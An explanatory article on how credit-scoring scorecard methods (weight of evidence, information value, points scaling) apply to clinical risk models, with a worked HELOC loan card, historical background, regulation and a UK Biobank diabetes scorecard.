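# Scorecard explanations for clinical AI: how credit-scoring methods turn risk models into points

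## Odds, risk models and the kinds of explanation clinicians are shown

A clinical scorecard is a table that gives a patient points for each of a few measurements. The total corresponds to a risk, and on many cards each range of totals carries a recommendation, such as referral within three months. Banks developed the usual method of building scorecards for loan decisions. Medical researchers have since adopted it, in part because a scorecard shows doctors the whole calculation behind a risk.

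The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which emergency doctors use when a patient may be bleeding from the upper gut, has eight items and a total from 0 to 23. Suppose a man arrives with black stools (1 point), a pulse of 104 (1 point) and a blood urea of 7.0 millimoles per litre (2 points), and scores nothing on the other five items, for a total of 4. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) surveys established scores and lists urgent endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera, as the action for any total of 1 or more. Most scores in that survey are built similarly, with five to ten routine items, whole-number points and thresholds linked to actions.

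The doctor now knows which action to take, but not the patient's probability of the outcome. Four points might mean twice the risk of two points, or much more than twice, depending on the scale the points are on. For scorecards built from a logistic regression, that scale is the log-odds.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with indigestion and 200 of them have an ulcer. The probability of an ulcer is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2. The odds are the number of patients with an ulcer divided by the number without one, 200/800, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −1.39. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative values mean the disease is less likely than not.

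Now suppose that 60% of the ulcer patients wake at night with pain, and 20% of the other patients do. Among the patients who wake there are then 120 with an ulcer and 160 without, which gives odds of 0.75. The symptom has tripled the odds. That factor of three is its likelihood ratio, 60% divided by 20%. On the logarithmic scale, multiplying by three becomes adding 1.10, and −1.39 plus 1.10 is −0.29, the log-odds for a patient who wakes at night. A second and a third symptom of the same strength, if each brought wholly separate evidence, would add 1.10 apiece:

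| Evidence so far | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
| One symptom | 0.75 | −0.29 | 43% |
| Two symptoms | 2.25 | 0.81 | 69% |
| Three symptoms | 6.75 | 1.91 | 87% |

Each symptom adds the same amount to the log-odds but a different amount to the probability. The second symptom adds 26 percentage points and the third only 18. In a clinic where 1% of patients had an ulcer, the first symptom would raise the risk to just 2.9%. Likewise, each point on a scorecard multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's existing risk.

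Adding weights like this is valid only if the findings are independent of one another among patients who have the disease, and also among patients who do not. Horvitz and Heckerman set out the condition formally in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, a paper from the 1980s that went online in 2014. Symptoms often violate this condition. Night pain and pain that eases after food may well occur in the same people, and a doctor who adds the full weight of both would count some of the evidence twice.

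Logistic regression deals with much of this overlap by estimating all the weights together. The model is a weighted sum:

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement, or a 1 or 0 for the presence or absence of a finding. The fitting procedure picks the weights b that make the outcomes in the data most probable. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a paper in the medical journal BMJ, gives an example model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. As in any logistic regression, each weight in the model is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that measurement goes up by one unit. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^−score), where the score is the weighted sum.

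With night pain as the only variable, a regression on the 1,000 patients gives b₀ = −2.08 and b₁ = 1.79. The odds of an ulcer are 0.125 among patients who sleep through the night and 0.75 among those who wake with pain. The second figure is six times the first, and b₁ is the natural logarithm of six. If the analyst adds a second symptom that overlaps with night pain, each symptom will typically get a smaller weight than it would have alone. To turn the regression into a scorecard, the analyst rescales the terms of the sum and rounds them to whole points.

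### How researchers judge a risk model

A model can rank patients well and still give the wrong percentages, so researchers measure the two separately. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, night pain alone has an AUC of 0.70. If we pick one patient with an ulcer and one without at random, only the ulcer patient has night pain 48% of the time, and the two tie 44% of the time, which counts as half.

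Average precision is more sensitive than AUC to errors among the patients ranked highest. Precision is the share of flagged patients who really have the disease. The analyst lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by the share of diseased patients newly flagged at that step. Flagging everyone with night pain catches 60% of the ulcers at a precision of 43%. Catching the remaining 40% means flagging everybody, at a precision of 20%. The average precision is therefore 0.34, against 0.20 for a random ranking. For rare diseases, average precision often gives a less favorable picture than AUC. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had an ulcer, the AUC would still be 0.70, but average precision would fall to 0.04, because nearly all the patients with night pain would be false alarms.

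Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. Doubling every log-odds in the table above would leave the order of the patients and the AUC unchanged, but it would turn a 20% risk into 6% and an 87% risk into 98%. In practice, calibration can fail when a hospital adopts a model from a place where the disease is more common. The model may still rank patients as well as before but overestimate their risks. On a card with referral bands, poor calibration can put a patient in the wrong band.

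### Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations

Some risk models add up ten terms, while others are neural networks with millions of weights that no clinician could follow. An intrinsic explanation is the model's full calculation. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate procedure, for a model whose calculation clinicians don't see. It can be useful, but it can also be wrong about how the model works.

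A points table is an intrinsic explanation when the card itself makes the prediction, so a doctor can check every step by hand. It is a post-hoc explanation when a more complex model makes the prediction and the card was fitted to imitate that model. The doctor then also needs to know the card's fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the model.

SHAP, probably the best-known post-hoc method, divides one patient's prediction among the input features, and its charts typically draw a bar for each. The method starts from a baseline, usually the model's average output, and adds the patient's feature values one at a time. Following a rule from game theory, a feature's share is the average change in the output when its value is added, taken over every possible order. In the night-pain regression, the baseline is a log-odds of −1.58, and the symptom contributes +1.29 for a patient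 who has it and −0.50 for one who does not. With one variable, the chart is equivalent to a points table with a shifted zero. In a large network, the shares usually have to be estimated, and the bars don't show the steps that produced the output.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For the man with 4 points, his stools, pulse and urea would all have to be different, because a single remaining point would keep him at the threshold for endoscopy.

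Written explanations give the reasons in sentences, for example that the patient's risk is high because his urea is raised and his pulse is fast. They can come from a clinician, a fixed template or a language model. How closely they match the model's calculation depends on how the reasons were obtained, and readers can't judge this from how fluent the explanation is. Several groups have run experiments on whether these formats help clinicians make decisions.

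### Early history

The idea of adding up evidence on a logarithmic scale is older than credit scoring. The philosopher C. S. Peirce called the quantity "weight of evidence" in 1878, and the likelihood ratio it is based on goes back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, according to the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* Alan Turing reached the idea independently in 1940 or 1941 while working on German ciphers. The main witness is I. J. Good, his statistical assistant at the time. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) reports that Turing used "factor in favour" of a hypothesis for the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies its odds, and that he worked with the logarithm of this factor. He named the base-10 unit the ban after Banbury, the town where printers produced the sheets on which the codebreakers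 entered their scores. A tenth of a ban was a deciban, so night pain in the example above would score 4.8 decibans.

Good thought a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can perceive, and he expected the unit to improve the judgement of doctors and lawyers. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, he recalled that the entries on the sheets were at first written with a decimal, such as 3.6, and that he proposed using whole numbers of half-decibans instead. The change lost little accuracy and saved a lot of writing and eyestrain. Makers of scorecards round their points for much the same reason.

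Lenders were adding points too, at first without any statistics. Kiviat (2019) describes early systems in which professionals earned more points than labourers and home owners more than renters, and anyone whose total passed a set mark got credit. In 1941 David Durand, a doctoral student writing for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applied discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups, to instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. By the 1950s the mail-order firm Spiegel's reportedly had a manual system in which teams of women worked with punch cards and 42-pound calculators (Poon, 2007). Poon argues that lenders came to share a common format largely because of the sales efforts of one company, Fair, Isaac, which built its first commercial scorecards in 1958.

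The designers of early medical diagnostic programs mostly turned away from formal probability, as Spiegelhalter (1987) noted in *Probabilistic Expert Systems in Medicine*, where he argued for its return. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used "certainty factors" between −1 and 1. For evidence that raises a probability, the factor is the rise divided by the largest rise still possible. Horvitz and Heckerman showed that certainty factors do not combine properly. With their figures of a 1% starting probability and a likelihood ratio of 99, a finding raises the probability to 50%, and its certainty factor is about 0.5. If other evidence has already raised the probability to 50%, the same finding raises it to 99%, and the factor is 0.98. The finding's weight of evidence is 4.6 in both cases. Horvitz and Heckerman named the Glasgow dyspepsia system as one of the few programs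 that had used a well-understood measure correctly.

That system, GLADYS, grew out of work that began in 1968, and its statistical method comes from Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984), *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*. Al-Barwani (1997) describes the program in *The Development and Evaluation of a Patient Workstation*. Patients with dyspepsia (persistent or recurrent discomfort in the digestive tract) answered questions on a screen, usually 30 to 50 from a stock of about 200, and could reply "probably" or "possibly" as well as yes or no. The program compared their answers with records of 1,200 earlier patients and calculated probabilities for ten classes of diagnosis, including ulcer, gallstones and gastric cancer. It then printed a "balance of evidence" for the doctor, with the points for and against each diagnosis.

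The weights behind those points came from combining Bayes' theorem with logistic regression. The method starts from the weight of evidence of each symptom, then uses a regression to adjust the weights for overlap between symptoms, so the symptoms don't need to be independent. Credit analysts build loan scorecards in nearly the same order. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues (1987) reduced the idea to an index of 14 simple questions for estimating the chance of an ulcer.

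*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposes using Good's definition to explain the output of machine-learning models. It draws on Good's proof that his measure is the only one, up to a constant factor, that meets three conditions: it depends only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, it combines with the starting probability to give the final one, and it adds up across pieces of evidence.

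*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes a screening tool that weights each behaviour by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, counts it once however often it occurs, and sums the weights. A total of 1.5 is a positive screen and 1.8 is high risk. One clear instance of stereotypy (repetitive movement) has a weight of 1.84, which alone is enough for the high-risk category. The designers set the weights provisionally from published effect sizes and prevalence estimates. To account for overlap, the formula caps the combined weight of the social and communication signs at 1.5 rather than using a regression.

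## A loan scorecard built step by step

Lenders keep most of their scorecards secret, but researchers have published one that anyone can check. It uses data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explainable machine learning: the anonymised credit records of 10,459 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan secured against the value of a house. Competitors had to predict from 23 variables which borrowers would default, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on their payments within two years. In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) built a conventional scorecard from three quarters of the records as a baseline for testing machine-learning models.

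Their card has 16 variables. Every applicant starts with 385 points, and a higher total means a lower risk, as is usual for loans. A difference of 20 points doubles or halves the odds of default. Three of the variables are:

| Variable | Range | Points | Applicants in this range who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate (a summary score from the credit bureau) | 67 or less | −11 | 78% |
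| | 68 to 72 | −2 | 58% |
| | 73 to 81 | 5 | 39% |
| | 82 or more | 14 | 19% |
| Share of credit limits in use | 60% or more | −13 | 78% |
| | 27% to 59% | −3 | 59% |
| | 26% or less | 8 | 35% |
| Number of satisfactory accounts | 11 or fewer | −16 | 67% |
| | 12 to 23 | 0 | 52% |
| | 24 or more | 7 | 45% |

Credit analysts mostly work in the order that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*. The analysts group the values of each variable, compute a weight of evidence (WoE) for each group, choose the variables, fit a logistic regression and finally convert the model to points.

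### Cutting each variable into bins

A logistic regression on raw numbers gives each variable a single weight, so it treats a rise in credit use from 10% to 20% of the limit the same as a rise from 60% to 70%. If the analyst first divides each variable into bins, each bin can have its own level of risk, and the finished model fits in a table.

Bücker and colleagues used an algorithm to make the first groupings. For each numeric variable, it found the cut point that best separated defaulters from the rest, measured by information value (IV, defined below). It then looked for further cut points in the resulting ranges and kept a new one only if it raised the IV by at least 5%. For categorical variables, the algorithm put every category with less than 2% of applicants into a "rest" group. It sorted the others by default rate and merged neighbours whose rates did not differ significantly.

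The analysts then adjusted the bins by hand. They merged some very small ones and repaired those that broke a competition rule requiring the risk to move in only one direction along certain variables, including the number of months since the applicant's last missed payment. The default rate did not move steadily across the automatic bins for this variable, so the analysts merged the second and third. The finished card takes 8 points from applicants who missed a payment in the last 18 months and gives 3 to the others. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) consider such monotone constraints essential for lending models, both for legal reasons and because they make the models easier to understand. Without them, a borrower could lose points because a missed payment was longer ago.

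Manual checks also catch groupings that make no sense. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, tried a popular program on German loan data. The program merged loan purposes that were next to each other in the data's alphabetical list, so loans for radios and televisions ended up in one bin with loans for repairs and retraining. Past lending practice can also distort an algorithm's results. Banks have often asked for a second debtor when an applicant's own finances looked weak, so loans with two debtors may show more defaults. Bücker and colleagues warn that a scorecard built on this pattern would raise an applicant's score if the second debtor withdrew.

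Fine bins capture random variation in the data as well as real differences in risk. Suppose an analyst divides borrowers who all have a 50% risk of default into bins of ten. By chance, about a third of the bins will have three or fewer defaults, or seven or more, and the card will score those borrowers as safer or riskier than the rest. A bin without any defaults causes a worse problem, because its WoE is minus infinity. Programs usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the counts.

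Coarse bins are steadier, but they hide differences within a range and create jumps at its edges. On the HELOC card, an applicant who uses 59% of their credit limits loses 3 points and one who uses 60% loses 13, so the second applicant's predicted odds of default are 41% higher.

One variable on the HELOC card seems to be binned too finely. Applicants with 12 or 13 revolving accounts (such as credit cards) with a balance lose 25 points, while those with 14 or more lose only 9. Each bin holds about 1% of the applicants, and it is hard to see why a fourteenth account would lower an applicant's risk. Many analysts require at least 5% of the sample in every bin, which would have ruled out both.

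Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, give a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost with coarse bins. They built two cards from a public set of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, a decision-tree algorithm chose the cut points under the 5% rule and a monotone constraint, and a second procedure chose the variables. For the second, the researchers did both by hand and preferred round numbers. The algorithm divided credit use into ten ranges, and the researchers divided it into five. On borrowers held back for testing, the AUC was 0.852 for the automatic card and 0.850 for the manual one. Average precision fell a little more, from 0.374 to 0.360, so the coarser card lost the most accuracy among the riskiest borrowers. One of the six variables also differed between the cards, so the bins may not explain the whole gap. Binning reduces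 accuracy in medicine too, as with the diabetes card in the next section.

Monotone rules have accepted exceptions. On the manual card, borrowers with one or two property loans gain 3 points and those with four or more lose 8, but borrowers with none lose 3. Someone without property loans has a shorter repayment record or none, so the lender knows less about them.

### Missing values

Analysts usually give missing values a bin of their own. In Poretschkin and Naeven's data, a fifth of the borrowers had no recorded income, and 5.5% of them defaulted, compared with 6.7% of all borrowers. Their default rate was close to that of borrowers earning between about 7,000 and 9,900 a month. If the researchers had filled the gaps with an average income, the card would have lost this information.

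A blank can also mean several things. In the HELOC data, according to *TIP* (2017), the code −9 marks people with no credit history, and −8 marks people with no usable enquiries or accounts. The code −7 means that an event, such as a missed payment, never happened. Bücker and colleagues added eleven yes-or-no variables to record such cases. One of them gives applicants with no valid date for their most recent credit enquiry 30 points, one of the largest bonuses on the card. Only 18% of these applicants defaulted. An enquiry usually follows an application for credit, so many of them may not have needed any.

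A bonus for missing data would be risky on a form that applicants fill in themselves, since they could gain points by leaving a line blank. Szepannek mentions that regulators may require lenders to prevent this. The HELOC variables come from a credit bureau, so applicants have less chance to withhold information.

### Weight of evidence and information value

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 200 of whom defaulted, and sorts them into three bins by their use of credit limits:

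| Credit use | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate | Share of all defaulters | Share of all non-defaulters | WoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 40 | 8% | 20% | 57.5% | −1.06 |
| Middle | 300 | 60 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.39 |

The WoE of a bin is the logarithm of a ratio of two shares:

WoE = ln(share of all defaulters in the bin / share of all non-defaulters in the bin)

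The high bin's WoE is ln(0.5/0.125) = ln 4 = 1.39. The middle bin holds the same share of both groups, so knowing that a borrower is in it doesn't change their estimated risk, and its WoE is zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues, like many credit analysts, invert the ratio, so a positive value means lower risk.

Adding a bin's WoE to the log-odds of the whole sample gives the bin's log-odds, which convert to its default rate. The sample has 200 defaulters and 800 others, so its log-odds are ln(200/800) = −1.39. For the high bin, the sum is −1.39 + 1.39 = 0, or a default rate of 50%. The sum is −1.39 for the middle bin, or 20%, and −2.44 for the low bin, or 8%. This works because a bin's odds equal the sample's odds multiplied by the ratio of the shares, and the WoE is the logarithm of that ratio. For the low bin, 40/460 = 200/800 × 0.20/0.575.

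The information value summarises how well the whole variable separates the two groups:

IV = sum over bins of (share of defaulters − share of non-defaulters) × WoE

The low bin contributes (0.20 − 0.575) × (−1.06) = 0.40, the middle bin nothing and the high bin 0.52, so the IV is about 0.92. The IV is also the average WoE among the defaulters (0.48) minus the average among the others (−0.43). Statisticians call this quantity the Jeffreys divergence between two distributions, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) develops the link between scorecards and information theory. Reversing the sign of the WoE leaves the IV unchanged if the analyst also reverses the difference between the shares.

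The lender can use the IV to compare ways of merging bins. Merging the low and middle bins would lower it from 0.92 to 0.73, while merging the middle and high bins would lower it to 0.63, so the first merger would lose less information.

By a common rule of thumb, a variable with an IV below 0.02 is useless for prediction, one between 0.1 and 0.3 is of medium strength, and one above 0.3 is strong. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends treating values above 0.5 with suspicion. A variable that strong may contain information that the lender only learned after the default, such as a note from the collections department. A lender would therefore examine the invented variable more closely.

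### From log-odds to points

The maker of a card chooses a scale by fixing two things: the number of points that doubles the odds (PDO), and the score that corresponds to some reference odds. Bücker and colleagues chose 20 points and a score of 500 at odds of 50 to 1, meaning 50 borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. The rest is arithmetic:

factor = PDO / ln 2 = 20 / 0.693 = 28.85

offset = 500 − factor × ln 50 = 387.1

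score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

An applicant with even odds of repayment scores 387, one with odds of 2 to 1 scores 407, and one with odds of 4 to 1 scores 427. The odds of repayment are the reciprocal of the odds of default, so a WoE that raises the risk of default lowers the score.

In the invented sample, four borrowers repaid for each one who defaulted, and the base score is 427. Borrowers in the high bin were as likely to default as to repay, so their odds of default are four times the sample's. Their WoE is the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Each doubling of the odds lowers the score by 20 points, so they score 387, which is 40 points below the base. Borrowers in the low bin gain 28.85 × 1.06 = 30.5 points.

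The same formula gives the HELOC card a starting total of 385. About 52% of the applicants in the data defaulted, so the odds of repayment were 0.92 to 1. No lender could sustain a default rate that high. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, attribute the 50% rate in their version of the HELOC data to how the sample was drawn.

An unusual default rate in the sample barely affects the WoEs, because they compare shares within each group. A lender could leave out three quarters of the non-defaulters at random without changing the shares much. The base score, however, depends directly on the default rate. A lender whose real default rate is 5% should use a base score of 472 on this scale, and its card would be badly calibrated if it kept the HELOC card's base score of 385.

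On the HELOC scale, one point changes the odds by 3.5%. Rounding to whole points shifts each variable by at most half a point, and over 16 variables the errors largely cancel, leaving a typical error of about one point in the total. If every variable were off by half a point in the same direction, the total would be 8 points off and the odds wrong by about a third. On a coarser scale, where five points double the odds, one point changes them by 15%, so rounding matters more. Rounding can also give neighbouring bins the same points. In Poretschkin and Naeven's automatic card, two neighbouring income ranges had slightly different WoEs but both came out at −3 points, and an analyst would probably merge them.

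### Combining variables that overlap

With several variables, the simplest method, called naive Bayes, is to add all their WoEs to the base log-odds. It needs the same independence as adding up symptoms, and credit variables rarely have it. People who are short of money tend to use up their credit limits, apply for new cards and miss payments at the same time.

The error is easy to see if the lender enters the same variable twice. For a borrower with high credit use, the sum is −1.39 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 1.39, which gives a predicted risk of 80%, although only half of such borrowers default. Real variables overlap less, but the effect can still be large. Sudjianto and Burakov sorted the HELOC variables into six groups, leaving out the external risk estimate. The six groups' separate IVs added up to 1.83, but their combined IV was only 1.32. The group describing the number and mix of accounts had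 an IV of 0.24 on its own, but added just 0.04 once the other five were known.

Logistic regression corrects for the overlap. On a loan card, the WoEs are its inputs:

log-odds of default = b₀ + b₁ × WoE₁ + b₂ × WoE₂ + …

With one variable, the fitted weight is 1 and b₀ is the base log-odds. With two copies of the same variable, the weights add to 1, for example one half each. When variables partly overlap, their weights usually fall in between. The points for a bin are −factor × b × WoE. If the weight for credit use is 0.8, borrowers in the high bin lose 28.85 × 0.8 × 1.39 = 32 points, instead of the 40 they would lose if credit use were the only variable.

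The corrections on the HELOC card are often larger than that, and they can be calculated from the published default rates. Applicants with an external risk estimate of 67 or less have a default rate of 78%, which corresponds to a WoE of about 1.18, or 34 points. The card deducts only 11, so the weight is about a third. The estimate summarizes the credit record, and the other 15 variables repeat much of its content. Having 11 or fewer satisfactory accounts corresponds to a loss of 18 points, and the card deducts 16, so this variable seems to carry information that the others lack.

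Because of the overlap, ranking variables by IV alone would fill a card with near-duplicates. Bücker and colleagues added variables one at a time, choosing each by its marginal information value. This measure compares each bin's observed WoE with the WoE the current model predicts for that bin, so a near-duplicate of a variable already on the card scores close to zero. They stopped when no remaining variable would add at least 0.01, which left 16 of the 34 candidates on the card.

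An analyst could also skip the WoE and fit a separate weight for every bin. A card with 20 variables of eight bins each would have about 160 weights to estimate, compared with 20 under the WoE method, and many of them would be unreliable if data were scarce. The WoE method also ties the points to the default rates, so the analyst only has to check that each weight has the right sign. Szepannek considers WoE coding the better choice for small samples and expects separate weights to predict better when data are plentiful. Another common method, used for some hospital scores, is to round the coefficients of an ordinary regression.

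Neither method handles a variable whose effect depends on another variable. Everyone in a bin gets the same points, so heavy credit card use lowers the score of an applicant with a spotless fifteen-year record as much as that of an applicant with a two-year record and recent missed payments. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated borrowers for whom a short credit history raised the risk at low credit use but lowered it at high credit use. When the length of the history mattered, its ordinary WoE pointed in the right direction only 28% of the time. They built the reversal into the simulation, so real lenders may seldom meet one so strong, but an ordinary scorecard would miss it.

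### Turning points into reasons for refusal

US law requires lenders to explain refusals. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, according to which consumers should benefit from knowing, for instance, that a recent job change was the problem. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, lenders cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score.

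A lender using a scorecard can find the reasons for rejecting an applicant by comparing the applicant's points on each variable with a benchmark. The variables on which the applicant falls furthest below the benchmark become the stated reasons. In its *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts as a benchmark either the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average points of all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

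Truthful refusal notices can give different main reasons depending on the benchmark. Suppose the HELOC card leads to a refusal for someone with ten satisfactory accounts (−16 points), 65% of their credit limits in use (−13) and a short average credit history (−13). The average applicant scores within one point of zero on each of these variables, so against this benchmark the main reason is the number of accounts. But suppose the people who narrowly passed average 0 points for the number of accounts and 6 for credit use. Compared with them, the refused applicant falls short by 16 points on accounts and 19 on credit use, so credit use becomes the main reason.

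Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this kind of change happens in their simulation, which used a model made of boosted decision trees. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, then with the narrowly passing applicants whose records were most similar. The main reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. One of them had recently missed payments and was using 53% of a credit limit. The random sample also used 53% on average, so missed payments were the main reason in the first comparison. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so credit use became the main reason.

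A lender may also state a reason in a few words, such as "length of residence", without explaining how the factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB does require the lender to name factors the system actually scored and to include all the principal ones, even if their link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. Chen and colleagues describe notices in which a credit-rating agency praised a customer for low credit use, "the lower the better", and warned them that having fewer than five accounts looked risky. The customer could not tell whether opening another account would help. With the points table, they could look up and compare both effects, but lenders do not have to supply it.

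### Accuracy against machine learning

Bücker and colleagues held back 2,615 applications and used them to compare the scorecard with random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines and two automated machine-learning systems. The more complex models had only slightly higher AUCs. The best result came from another logistic regression, which used smooth curves instead of bins for 13 variables.

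Simple models have also done well on the HELOC data in other work. In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023), two simpler neural networks that add up a separate effect for each variable performed about as well as an ordinary one. In the competition, the runners-up found that a linear model beat a random forest, and Chen and colleagues won an award with ten small regressions feeding into one more. Bücker and colleagues attribute the scorecard's good performance to the simple structure of the data and their careful manual preparation of it. Their other models used the raw variables instead.

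The gap can be larger elsewhere. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.792 and a logistic regression 0.734. Careful binning might have closed some of that gap. *Logistic Regression and the Scorecard* cites a 2022 comparison in which well-binned cards came within one or two percent of the AUC of tuned tree models. A card therefore seems to lose little accuracy on ordinary credit-bureau data. Bücker and colleagues expect machine learning to gain ground as lenders turn to larger and messier sources, such as individual transactions, because binning hundreds of variables by hand is slow and expensive.

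### Does a scorecard "infer"?

The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which brings heavy obligations. But the act applies only to AI systems, and the key part of its definition is that such a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Credit companies have questioned whether a logistic regression does that.

Both sides can cite the drafting history. The European Commission's first draft listed general statistical procedures among AI methods. A later draft by the member states' governments named logistic regression as a machine-learning technique. The final text dropped the list. In non-binding guidelines from 2025, the Commission appears to put linear and logistic regression outside the definition. It argues that these methods have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Poretschkin and Naeven point out that, according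 to the act's recitals, the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing.

They propose to grade systems by how much the data, rather than the developers, determined the model:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Rules written by experts |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression on variables chosen by hand |
| 2 | Which of several listed options to use | Automatic selection of variables |
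| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees, including automatic binning |
| 4 | How the model represents its inputs | Deep neural networks |

Their scheme grades the whole workflow by its highest-level step. Their manual card is at level 1, and their automatic card is at level 3 because a decision tree chose its cut points. They conclude that levels 3 and 4 meet the definition and that the status of levels 1 and 2 is unclear. A card stays at level 3 if an analyst merges two similar bins that an algorithm proposed, but it drops to a lower level if the analyst replaces the algorithm's cut points. By this test the HELOC card is at level 3, since an algorithm made the first cuts and the analysts only adjusted them.

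Poretschkin and Naeven's two cards score late payments of 30 to 59 days almost identically. Both give 8 points to borrowers with none. One card deducts 13 points for one late payment and 28 for two or more, and the other deducts 14 and 29. Yet under this scheme one card would be a high-risk AI system, and the other might not be AI at all. An applicant refused by either would need the same protection, and a lender could perhaps avoid the law by redrawing the bins by hand. One argument for the distinction is that an analyst who sets every cut point has at least had to look at each one and can be asked to justify it.

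Lenders have some time to settle the question, because the EU AI Act's high-risk rules now apply to credit scoring from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026). Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks were pleased with the postponement. The IT Finanzmagazin article also reports that ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their models for bias soon, since retraining takes months. Simple models need these tests too. For example, Alcarva's logistic regression used no sensitive attributes, but its ratio of favourable outcomes for a marginalised group to those for other applicants was only 0.67.

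## A diabetes scorecard from UK Biobank data

Type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and blood sugar rises, is well suited to a medical scorecard. It usually develops over years, and a better diet, more exercise or medication can delay it, so it helps to know early who is at risk. *Prediction of type 2 diabetes mellitus onset using logistic regression-based scorecards* (Edlitz and Segal, 2022) describes two scorecards for estimating this risk, one that needs only scales and a tape measure and one that needs four blood tests.

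Edlitz and Segal used data from UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. They studied the volunteers who returned for a second or third visit, leaving out anyone who already had diabetes at the first visit or took drugs for it. They also excluded people whose HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, was 6.5% or more, the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. This left 44,709 people, of whom 1.79%, or about 800, reported diabetes at the later visit. The two visits were 7.3 years apart on average.

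The researchers fitted their models on 25,025 of these people, used another 10,724 to choose between models, and kept 8,960 for the final test. Only about 158 people in the test group developed diabetes, so the accuracy figures are less certain than the study's size suggests.

One referee, whose report eLife published with the article, objected to how the study defined its outcome. Participants reported on a touchscreen whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes, so someone who became ill a year after the first visit counted the same as someone who became ill just before the second. The referee also pointed out that people who come back are a selected group, and that another study had found 7,513 cases in the full Biobank data. Edlitz and Segal replied that Biobank invites people back at random and that its assessment centres collect more complete data than hospital records do. Random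 invitations don't remove this selection problem, because people still decide whether to accept. The researchers also added models based on age at diagnosis, which gave similar results.

### From 798 features to two short cards

Edlitz and Segal began with 798 possible predictors, including diet, mood, medication and blood tests. They dropped those with data missing for more than half of the participants, which left 279, and added genetic data. They sorted all of these into 13 groups and trained a separate model of boosted decision trees on each group. The results for some of the groups, with HbA1c also tested alone, were:

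| Features | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c alone | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| All blood tests | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Body measurements | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Lifestyle and physical activity | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Diet | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Age and sex | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Genetics | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Everything together | 0.91 | 0.27 |

A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.02, the share of people who developed diabetes. One blood test was more useful than any group of features that weren't blood tests, and adding those groups to the 59 available blood tests improved the predictions very little.

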